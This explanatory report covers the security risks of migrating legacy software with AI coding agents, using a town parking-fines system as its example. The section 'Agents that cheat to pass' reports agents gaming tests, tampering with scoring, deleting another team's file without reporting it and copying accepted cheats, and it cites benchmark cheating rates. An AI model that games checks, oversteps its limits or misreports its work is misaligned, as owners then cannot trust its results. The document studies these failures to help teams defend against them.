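A third copy of the reviewer reduces the number of missed flaws to about 15, nearly all of them the difficult kind. A different check that also misses 30% of flaws, but has no special trouble with those 20, would leave only 9 if it followed the first review. The owner therefore gains more by adding one person, conventional tool or unrelated model than by adding several more copies of the same reviewer.

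Tests written by the same model as the code can miss the same flaws. A model that doesn't recognize the danger of pasting a surname into an SQL query will probably not test the surname O'Brien, whose apostrophe could break the query, and may approve the code when asked to review it. Krieger's overnight tests were partly protected against this. Claude wrote both the new program and the tests, but the expected answers came from the old Python program. Claude could still have left out inputs that would reveal a flaw. Inputs that the model didn't choose can come from real requests, past security reports and a tester who hasn't seen the new code.

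### Agents that cheat to pass

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. In a comparison like Krieger's, it could write a program that detects the seven scenarios and prints stored answers. It could also have the new program secretly run the old one, which the team can prevent by testing on a machine where the old program isn't installed.

Gray Swan, a security company, began publishing figures on such behaviour in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free space in a shared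 build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

The figures below for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows how many times each model would cheat in 200 similar tasks at the given rate.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected in 200 tasks |
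|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 102 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 126 |

Gray Swan designed its scenarios to measure cheating, and most files in a translation may give an agent no reason to cheat, so these results are not forecasts for a migration. Agents are probably more likely to cheat near the end, when the only tests still failing are those they couldn't pass honestly. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports this, since models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The choice of model matters a great deal, but even with the best one, a migration of several hundred tasks could contain a few results that an agent achieved by cheating.

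Cheating also inflates the pass rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. On average, they passed 41.5% but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Stronger instructions against cheating, with a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after such instructions, and some cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test equipment. Many of the cheats relied on published solutions. A private business system wouldn't have these, but its tests do have expected answers that an agent might find.

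A migration's instructions may encourage agents to cheat on tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone. When the instructions included one more sentence, saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

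An AI reviewer approved only one of these 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record then cheated themselves, although the record nearly always marked it as rejected. A migration team should therefore keep rejected code away from agents that are still working. Warnings about the faulty test from an honest agent also reduced cheating. In one experiment, the number of cheats fell from 61 among 80 agents to 12 after one warning and two after a second.

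In Vaid's tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Some inherited tests are likely to be wrong, such as one that expects notice 00000000 to work. The instructions should therefore let an agent report a test as faulty and stop, and a person should count such a report as finished work. The team can also make cheating harder, for instance by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes like this cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without lowering the share of tasks completed. Those two figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

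Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added little. Hidden tests are still useful in a migration because they catch honest mistakes, as they did in the interpreters that Wang and colleagues translated into Rust.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Tests cannot cover every input. An input of just eight bytes has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and a machine that tested a million a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all. A formal proof covers every input because it is derived from the program itself, without running it. Writing such a proof used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

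Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so each already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed it generated input. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which state exactly what to prove. Claude then wrote the proofs.

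EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these test programs, once compiled, will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a program of 18,000 machine instructions that needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 for each instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a program called Rocq checks every step. The result therefore doesn't depend on trusting the model that wrote them. This removes much of the problem of independence, because Rocq will reject a proof that relies on a model's mistaken belief about the code.

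The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Finding these bugs may be the most immediate benefit for an owner. An attempted proof fails where the code is wrong, which can lead an engineer to a flaw that no test had reached.

### What a proof leaves out

If someone proved all this about font-reader, the package that FINES uses for its receipts, a malicious font file under 64 MB could not corrupt memory through the functions that the fuzz test calls, but FINES might call other functions. The town's server also probably has an x86 processor, for which the compiler produces different instructions, and the proof would not automatically apply to those.

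Researchers are working on that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof of its kind for a complete x86 Linux program. Like Anthropic, they reason about the compiled program instead of its source code, so they don't have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. The original programming language also hardly matters, which is useful for migrations because they may leave a system written in several languages.

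A larger omission is the property itself. SQL injection doesn't crash a program, and nor does showing Adams's fine to Baker, so a flawless proof that FINES never crashes would allow both. To protect against them, someone has to state the rule. The rule for refunds might be that, for every notice:

total refunded ≤ min(amount paid, 200)

A proof assistant could probably establish that the `refund` function enforces the refund limit, since the function adds up earlier refunds before it approves a new one. But the proof might assume that the function handles one request at a time, while a web server can handle many at once. If two requests for $150 on the same notice arrived together, the function could find no earlier refunds for either, approve both, and pay out $300. The town would then exceed the limit despite a valid proof, because the proof's assumption was false.

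In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of Anthropic's agent software. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including faults in the timing of simultaneous operations like the one above. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. If the model that wrote the code also makes these choices, it can repeat its misunderstanding in the specification, and the checker won't detect the error. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis, so they have an interest in experts being needed.

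Some code comes with a specification that other people wrote. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. *who watches the watchers* describes another version of zlib that ten agents wrote and proved. A migration could use such components where they exist. An old benefits program rarely has a comparable standard, and its owner may be unsure which of its behaviors are rules and which are accidents.

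Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but warns, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A buyer should ask a vendor exactly which property was proved, what code it covers and what assumptions the proof makes. The town's refund rule fits on one line, so a supervisor who can't read Python or Rocq can still check that it is the right rule. The supervisor can also say whether two residents might ever ask for the same refund at once.

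## Controls on packages and builds

Even if the parking office proves its refund rule, FINES still runs code that strangers wrote, including the receipt-maker and font-reader packages. After the agent requests these packages, they pass through several machines before reaching the town's web server, and the town can check them at each step.

### From a request to a release

When the agent asks for receipt-maker, the request goes to the town's internal package server, which offers only packages on an approved list. The list prevents the agent from installing a package whose name it invented, and prevents a stranger's package from replacing a private one. Someone once judged each listed package suitable, but the list can't show whether the publisher's account has changed hands since.

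Suppose the town has approved version 4.2.0. The lockfile records that version with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Nobody knows how to make a different file with the same SHA-256 checksum, so if the registry later delivers another file under the same version number, the checksums won't match and the installation stops. This is called pinning. It ensures that the town gets the same file every time, even if the first copy was malicious.

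Build steps need pinning too. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, agents referred to ready-made GitHub steps by a label such as v4, which the publisher can move to different code. Schneider reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that on 24 June 2026 attackers pointed the labels of a widely used step, codfish/semantic-release-action, at their own code. Any project that relied on one of these labels could have run that code at its next build. Pinning the step to a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code, would have kept the project on the old code.

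Some packages contain a script that runs during installation. In March 2026 an attacker poisoned axios, a JavaScript package with about 100 million downloads a week. According to daniakash's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, the malware contacted its operators within two seconds of someone running `npm install`. Blocking install scripts, except for the few packages that need them, removes one way for malware to start. But the package's other code still runs when FINES loads it, which is how one of the two malicious LiteLLM releases worked.

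A scanner then compares the lockfile with lists of known flaws. A clean result means only that nobody had listed a flaw in those versions by that day, so the town should repeat the scan daily after release. Other tools block packages listed in a malware database, but they accept outdated releases that aren't in it.

Next, the build machine assembles FINES. In an isolated build, the machine starts clean and has no internet connection, so it can use only the pinned files. In a reproducible build, the same source and tools produce exactly the same bytes on any machine. If the town and its hosting company each build FINES and get different checksums, one machine may have added something. Developers often have to remove harmless differences first, such as a build time stored in the program. Matching checksums make tampering during the build unlikely, but both copies would still contain the flaw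 in font-reader.

The build service then signs the finished file with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file was signed with that private key and has not changed since. However, anyone who steals the private key can sign malware that passes the same check.

Provenance is a verifiable record of how a file came about. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sets requirements for such records. Simplified, the one for FINES might look like this:

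```text
file:       fines-2.0.tar, sha256 9f2c...
source:     town/fines, commit 41d7...
built by:   the town's release workflow
inputs:     receipt-maker 4.2.0, font-reader 1.9.3, with checksums
signed by:  the build service
```

SLSA's first build level requires only that a record exists. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the steps that build the program. The web server can then refuse any file without a valid record from the town's repository. This check would stop a thief who replaced the finished program just before release.

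A signed build record shows where software came from but does not show that it is free of flaws. In the Amazon Q attack, an accurate record would have traced the malicious release to the official source and looked normal. Records also help only if somebody checks them, as the Nx attack showed.

### Listing what is inside

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. When a flaw in font-reader becomes public, the town can search its SBOMs and see at once which programs contain the package, provided the lists are complete.

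CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* describes what a list of a program's components should contain. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in 13 other countries. The document recommends listing every component, including transitive dependencies, whereas the 2021 edition required only the top level. New fields include each component's checksum and licence, the name and version of the tool that made the list, and the stage at which the tool ran. The stage matters because a tool that reads the source code before the build may find different components from one that examines the finished program. The SBOM should also indicate whether missing information is unknown to its author or being withheld.

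CISA also treats code that a developer copies from another project as a dependency. AI agents make such copies hard to track, because a model can reproduce part of a library from memory without anyone knowing where it came from. A scanner that relies on the lockfile will miss the copy, so it won't warn the town when somebody finds a flaw in the original.

An author can sign an SBOM to show that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The signature doesn't show that the SBOM is accurate or complete. CISA leaves that to other checks, such as searching the finished program for unlisted components.

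### What a migration's record should add

An SBOM and a provenance record start from the new source code. Neither shows how an agent turned the old program into that code, so a migration team should keep a further record for each piece of work:

```text
old code:      FINES.CBL, lines 210-388
new code:      lookup.js and receipt.js, commit 41d7...
model:         provider and exact version
instructions:  migration rules, version 12, sha256 c03e...
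tools:         agent software, compiler and tool servers, with versions
differences:   test shortcut 00000000 removed on purpose
approved by:   J. Ortiz, who read the permission checks and test results
```

If the town discovers that version 12 of its rules led the agent to paste text into database queries, it can find every file the agent wrote under those rules. It can also find all of a particular model's work if it learns that the model often picks the wrong template package.

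The mapping from old code to new is useful even before release. If lines 389 to 402 of the COBOL program have no counterpart in any new file, someone should find out what they did. They may be dead code or a permission check that the agent dropped. The mapping records which new code a person or tool claimed as the replacement, but it can't show that the new code does the same job.

The pipeline should write the record, because an agent might misreport which tools it used or what it changed. The approval should include the approver's name and what they examined, since the word "approved" alone doesn't show how thorough the review was. If the instructions contain confidential details, the team can store the instructions separately and put only their checksum in the record.

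The town can't repeat the translation exactly, even with a complete record, because a model's output varies between runs. Reproducible builds can start only from the translated source code, so the town must keep that code rather than rely on regenerating it.

### The newest version or one that is a week old

A new release may fix a flaw that attackers already know about, or it may contain malware that nobody has noticed. Vishal Agarwal, a technology executive quoted by ReversingLabs, says that "patch fast and pin tight" are "in structural conflict".

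The argument for waiting is that people usually find malicious releases quickly. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten attacks, eight of which had an attack window of less than a week. A seven-day wait would have protected most users from those eight. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the malicious axios versions were discovered about three hours after their release.

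Critics cited by Socket, a security company, reply that attackers can outwait the delay, for example by having their code do nothing for a month. They can, but this also gives researchers more time to find the code. The delay might become less effective if everybody used it, because early victims sometimes raise the alarm, but security companies would still examine new releases.

The strongest argument for taking the newest version, and the one behind YUL, is that delays leave known flaws in place. But most delay isn't deliberate. Sharma and colleagues cite an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version. Waiting another seven days adds little to that for ordinary updates, but it could matter a lot when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

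Package managers and update tools have therefore added waiting periods that allow exceptions. Nesbitt describes several. In an account published by pnpm (2025), a newsroom says it exempts a single version from the wait when that version contains a critical fix.

| Tool | How an urgent fix gets through |
|---|---|
| Dependabot (update proposals on GitHub) | Security updates skip the three-day default automatically |
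| Hex (Elixir) | The wait ends if the installed version has a security advisory or its publisher has retired it |
| Bundler (Ruby) | A developer sets the wait to zero for one command |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | A developer adds the package or version to a list of exceptions |
| Cargo (Rust, experimental) | A developer requests an exact version, which the lockfile records |

A pnpm exception is safer if it names an exact version rather than a whole package, because a permanent exception for the package would also allow any later poisoned release. Cargo avoids this problem because it has no list of exceptions.

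Nesbitt found no discussion of waiting periods for Maven or Gradle, the main tools for fetching Java packages, so an owner moving from COBOL to Java can't rely on a built-in setting. Update bots can delay the updates they propose, but they don't stop a developer or an agent from installing a package released ten minutes earlier.

Waiting periods can also be counted from the wrong date. Dependabot dates a GitHub build step by the commit its label points to, so a release published yesterday can pass a seven-day wait if that commit is 100 days old.

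### A rule for urgent fixes

The town could adopt this rule for all its packages, including transitive dependencies:

1. Install a release only after it has been public for seven days.
2. If the installed version has a serious flaw, first look for an older release that doesn't have it and has no other serious flaws.
3. If there is none, allow one exact version to skip the wait, provided that a vulnerability database outside the publisher's control lists it as the fix and that attackers could reach the flaw in the town's program.
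4. Before release, have a person compare the new version's code with the old, and test it on a machine without keys or install scripts.
5. If no trustworthy fix exists, turn off the affected feature.

The outside database matters because an attacker who has stolen a publisher's account can describe malware as an urgent security fix. If the town can't tell whether attackers could reach the flaw, it should assume they could.

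The rule would have kept out the poisoned axios releases of 31 March 2026. According to daniakash, they were available for about four hours, so they would have been gone long before the seven days ended. An attacker had published them with a stolen token, so there would have been no reason to list them as a fix in an outside database.

The LiteLLM attack a week earlier is a test case for the second step. A town that followed the rule would not have installed either malicious release. If a town had installed one before adopting the rule, it could return to an earlier version without an exception, but it would still have to replace every key the malware might have copied.

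The Brotli flaw of October 2026 required upgrading quickly, because every earlier version of Bun had the flaw and going back would not have helped. If a program used Bun to fetch compressed pages from untrusted sites, a strict seven-day wait would have left it exposed after attackers could learn about the flaw from the fix. The rule would instead have admitted only version 1.4.4, once a database listed it. The unresolved HTTP/2 regression in that version is a good reason to keep the test in step four even when time is short.

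The rule also delays fixes that a publisher releases without announcing a flaw, and it doesn't stop malware that stays hidden for more than a week. Two of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had windows of at least a week.

The town can enforce the wait on its internal server by hiding releases until they are seven days old. An agent can then take the newest version available there, and developers can't bypass the wait by running a command on their own machines. A check like YUL's would work with this setup if it looked up the latest version on the internal server instead of the public registry.

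### Evidence that the controls reduce harm

Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image in March, which is some direct evidence in its favour. But one incident can't show how often pinning helps, and Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 paper arguing that pinning alone can't defend against attacks on packages.

In one study, projects with automated update proposals upgraded 1.6 times as often as others. More upgrades probably mean fewer old flaws, though the teams that choose such tools may be more careful anyway. In a separate experiment, a check on install commands caught 10 of 11 staged attacks on coding agents, but real attackers would adapt to the check.

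Woodruff's analysis shows what a wait could have prevented, but not what happened to organisations that waited. There is even less evidence for SBOMs. CISA writes that they significantly improve response time after a flaw is discovered, but gives no measurements. OpenSSF says that attacks in spring 2026 "underscored the need for strong provenance", but this is a judgement about the attacks rather than a measurement of how much provenance helps.

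An owner can test its controls with harmless attacks and drills. The town could request a made-up package, submit a finished program for release after changing one byte of it, and time how long it takes to find every system that contains font-reader.

### Official advice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of recommended practices for any software producer. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page lists version 1.1 as final. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 and planned to finish it by 31 March 2026. The draft adds a practice for reliable updates and another for continuous improvement, so a contract that requires "the SSDF" should name a version.

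NIST has also finalised a supplement for generative AI, SP 800-218A. It covers the development of AI models, so following it doesn't show that an owner has safely used a model to rewrite a program.

CISA's SBOM document is also advisory and explicitly creates no new requirements. CISA and its G7 partners published separate guidance in May 2026 for systems that contain AI, such as the parking office's refund chat.

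OpenSSF (2025) offers instructions for developers to give coding assistants. An assistant should use the official package manager, avoid obscure or invented packages, specify exact versions or ranges, and generate an SBOM. It should also prefer the latest stable release. This conflicts with a waiting period unless the town's server limits which releases the assistant can see. The instructions are sensible, but a prompt can't enforce them, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

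### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is law. It covers hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives three dates for its application:

- 11 June 2026: the rules for organisations that assess products
- 11 September 2026: the duty to report attacks
- 11 December 2027: the remaining requirements

From December 2027, manufacturers must take care that third-party components, including free ones, don't make a product insecure. They must sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test it regularly and fix flaws "without delay". A waiting period with no exception for security fixes would be hard to reconcile with the duty to fix flaws promptly. Manufacturers must also support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time.

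The Act also requires an SBOM, but it need only cover top-level dependencies. For FINES, such a list could name receipt-maker and leave out font-reader, the package with the flaw. CISA advises listing every component, which is more than the Act requires and would include font-reader.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties already apply. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says that manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, these duties also cover old products that the manufacturer no longer supports.

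Many migrations fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance, explains that software that people only use remotely is generally not covered. A European town that ran FINES on its own server would probably be exempt, but a company that sold a parking program for towns to install would not.

Most of the Act's duties apply to a product first sold before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. The tests for a substantial modification include whether the change alters the product's purpose or significantly changes its security risks. Translating software into another programming language may keep its purpose but replace every package, so it may not count as an ordinary update. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the manufacturer under the Act, even if somebody else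 designed the original. The guidance doesn't require a modified older product to comply as a whole, but this may help little if a rewrite has changed nearly all of it.

A manufacturer that sells a migrated version of its software may still have to repair the previous one. Once the main requirements apply, a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version is allowed to fix flaws in only the latest version if existing customers can get it free and don't have to pay to change their hardware or software. A company that moved its product from a mainframe to another platform could easily fail the second condition, and would then have to keep repairing the old program for the rest of its support period.

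## Whether to migrate, patch or isolate the old system

Tests, package controls and build records all cost money, and an owner could avoid much of that cost by not migrating. For the parking office, the options look like this:

| Option | In the parking office | Main security problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | FINES keeps running on its terminal | Nobody repairs newly found flaws |
| Isolate it | The town cuts FINES off from every network except the clerks' | An attacker who gets into that network can still reach it |
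| Patch it with AI help | Agents search the COBOL and its platform for flaws, and engineers repair them | Some flaws are in software the town can't change |
| Replace it piece by piece | A new look-up page comes first, and late fees and payments follow over two years | Old and new parts need connections, which someone has to protect |
| Replace it at once | The town switches to the new program in one weekend | All the new mistakes arrive on the same day |

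### The argument for staying

The argument for keeping old code starts from the premise that people have already found and fixed many of its flaws. Google (2024) supports this with data on how long vulnerabilities survive. If λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability in years, the share of the original flaws that remain after *t* years is roughly e^(−t/λ). Based on lifetimes from a large study of open-source software, five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, or 7.4 times fewer based on lifetimes from Google's own Android and Chromium. These ratios correspond to average lifetimes of about 4.1 and 2.5 years.

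The formula is not a reliable guide to very old business software. It implies that 20-year-old code has 130 to 3,000 times fewer flaws than new code, which is hard to believe of a COBOL program that no security researcher has ever examined. Flaws don't disappear with age unless somebody finds and fixes them, and many people look for them in Android and Chromium. The lifetimes also exclude flaws that nobody has found yet.

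The second premise is that new code hasn't been through this process, so a rewrite starts it again. Mozilla's *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* gives an example from before AI agents. When engineers rewrote the part of Firefox that applies styles to web pages, they brought back a serious flaw that Mozilla had already fixed in the C++ version. The fix was one extra check on a type of image, which the engineers overlooked. Mozilla had tests for this kind of flaw, but to speed up testing it had temporarily switched off the mechanism those tests relied on.

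Before Firefox's style code was rewritten in Rust, 69 security bugs had been found in it since 2002, and 51 of them would have been impossible in Rust. A rewrite in a memory-safe language can therefore lose old fixes to a program's logic and still prevent most of the security bugs that made fixes necessary.

Google's newer figures support the same conclusion. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability, fixed before release, in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 for Android's C and C++. Even if five years of repairs cut the C and C++ figure by a factor of 7.4, about 135 per million lines would remain.

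The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because the Rust code is younger and people have had less time to find its flaws. Google's engineers also wrote much of it from scratch, whereas an agent may translate old code line by line. About 4% of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks, close to the 3.5% in Bun, but the audit of Bun found unsound functions left over from the translation. An owner may therefore not get Android's results from a quick port.

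Google concludes from the two premises that rewriting brings smaller returns as code gets older. Android's developers therefore leave most old code in place, repair it when necessary and write new parts in memory-safe languages. Google simulated this approach for a code base that doubles every six years, and memory-safety flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing. In Android itself, these flaws fell from 76% of all vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

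This is good evidence for leaving old code alone in a system like Android, which grows quickly and whose owner keeps patching it. Many legacy systems hardly grow, so writing only the new parts in a safe language would change little. Many also run on platforms that nobody patches any more.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how they worked. In the first, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. In the second, an error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request.

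On one common type of server, an attacker could use the first flaw to run code without logging in. The attack would happen before any of the website's own code ran, so repairing that code would not have prevented it.

The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every version from 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected. A PHP developer had noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing another problem, but nobody knew how to exploit the flaws, and the security team couldn't agree on a fix. Every proposed fix risked breaking websites, letting attackers crash servers or forcing changes to many third-party extensions.

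On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif and a team at OpenAI separately reported that the problem was exploitable. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits Calif's working attack partly to AI. This weakens the first premise of the argument for staying, because two of PHP's worst flaws survived for over ten years even though it is among the most widely used programs in the world.

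*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, defenders had about nine weeks before the first observed attack attempts, which *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates to 17 October. Whittaker thinks those attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

The official releases covered only PHP 8.2 and later. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) describes how one web host patched all its shared and managed servers within a day and moved managed sites on older versions to 8.2. These upgrades had been put off for years and had to be done overnight. They gained the sites little time, because official support for 8.2 ends on 31 December 2026.

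Owners of older versions had some help, but it is unreliable. OffSeq notes that patches in source form existed for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, and some hosts and Linux distributions keep repairing old versions themselves. But Greenough's *WordPress PHP Versions 2026* points out that the project's next round of critical fixes, in November, didn't cover these older versions. At the end of that month, 31% of WordPress sites were running a version that the project no longer fixes.

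No wave of break-ins followed the October release, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low harm doesn't show that staying on an old version was safe, because large hosts had received the fixes early and the flaws were hard to exploit. Owners can't count on either of these conditions next time.

The PHP2Shell case is a strong argument against unsupported platforms, but a weaker one against old code. A 15-year-old website on PHP 8.4 needed only a routine update. Translating it into another language would also have removed the exposure, and brought the other benefits and risks of a migration.

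The PHP case also shows the limits of patching with AI help. Since 1 July the PHP team had published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person works on every patch. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the October fixes was incomplete and that the developers had to correct it in November, along with other critical flaws. The foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the danger became clear only with the August reports, so an owner shouldn't rely on a single scan.

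AI search reduces the advantage of old code in another way. If agents can find vulnerabilities in weeks that used to take researchers years to find, an owner can do much of that searching on new code before release. Agents can search the old code too, so the better choice depends on which version the owner can repair.

### The break-even point

The rates that Chang and colleagues measured allow a rough calculation of when translation leaves a program with fewer vulnerable files. Their VIR is the share of secure files that become vulnerable, and their VPR is the share of vulnerable files that stay so. If a share *s* of the old files is vulnerable, then:

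share after translation = s × VPR + (1 − s) × VIR

Translation helps if this is smaller than *s*, which means that *s* must be greater than VIR / (1 − VPR + VIR):

- average of all translations: 0.369 / (1 − 0.654 + 0.369) ≈ 52%
- C and C++ to Rust: 0.182 / (1 − 0.545 + 0.182) ≈ 29%

At the average rates, translation would reduce the number of vulnerable files only if more than half of the old files were vulnerable, because it made 36.9% of the secure files vulnerable but repaired only 34.6% of the vulnerable ones. This threshold ranges from 43% for Qwen2.5-Max to 60% for Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT-4o mini introduced more new flaws than Qwen2.5-Coder, but its threshold is lower because it preserved fewer of the old ones.

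Suppose a program has 1,000 files, of which 200 handle passwords, queries or other sensitive matters. Fifty of those 200 are vulnerable, and the other 800 files have no protections that translation could remove. At the average rates, translation leaves about 33 of the 50 vulnerable and adds 55 new vulnerable files, for a total of 88. At the Rust rates, the total is about 55, slightly more than the original 50.

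These figures are not a forecast for a migration in late 2026, because the models were older, nobody reviewed or repaired their translations, and every file either had a serious flaw or had once had one. For that last reason, the example applies the rates to only 200 files. The formula also gives a flaw on a public login page the same weight as one in a report that two accountants can open.

Review and repair are easy to add to the calculation. Suppose the owner checks the new code and repairs a fraction *c* of the vulnerable files, whether the flaw is old or new. The share after translation is then multiplied by 1 − *c*, and the threshold falls:

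| Vulnerable new files repaired | Break-even, average | Break-even, C/C++ to Rust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 29% |
| Half | 22% | 11% |
| Three quarters | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 4% | 2% |

Good checking therefore matters more than the choice of model. But the table compares a checked new program with an unchecked old one, which is unfair if the owner could have put the same effort into checking the old code. If checks repair the same fraction of vulnerable files in both, the threshold returns to 52%, or 29% for Rust.

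Checking for flaws strengthens the case for migration only if the checks work better on the new code than on the old. This is plausible for a COBOL system that few people can read and no modern scanner covers. If the owner could repair half of the vulnerable files in the old program and 90% in the new one, the average threshold would be about 8%. But a team that has maintained a C program for 20 years may find flaws in it more easily than in Rust that an agent wrote last week.

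Restricting the code an agent may write can also lower the threshold. Chang and colleagues report that translations from C that stayed entirely within safe Rust introduced no vulnerabilities. With a VIR of zero, translation can only reduce the number of vulnerable files. The files in that part of the experiment had only memory errors, so the result doesn't extend to lost permission checks.

### Which systems suit which option

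Leaving a system alone makes sense mainly when it will soon be switched off, its platform still receives fixes, and few people can reach it. The owner should set a date to reconsider the decision, because each of these conditions can change even if nobody modifies the program.

Isolation suits a system that has few users and doesn't need the internet. During the PHP emergency, the security practitioner Sanabria advised owners to patch public websites first and to treat PHP inside routers, storage devices and office equipment as low risk unless untrusted networks could reach it. Isolation leaves the old flaws in place, so an attacker may need only one infected computer inside the network to exploit them. It is therefore best as a temporary measure, or for equipment whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

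The parking office could isolate FINES and still let residents look up their fines. Each night, FINES would export the amounts owed to a small new web page with no connection back to FINES. Someone who broke into the page could read that day's copy but couldn't alter a fine. The town would have a few hundred lines of new code to check instead of a whole translated system.

Patching is the best choice when the platform is still supported and someone can repair and test the old code. It is also the fastest response to a known flaw. It becomes impossible when no one maintains the flawed component, or when the repair would require the modernisation the owner has been avoiding, as with the Environmental Protection Agency's system.

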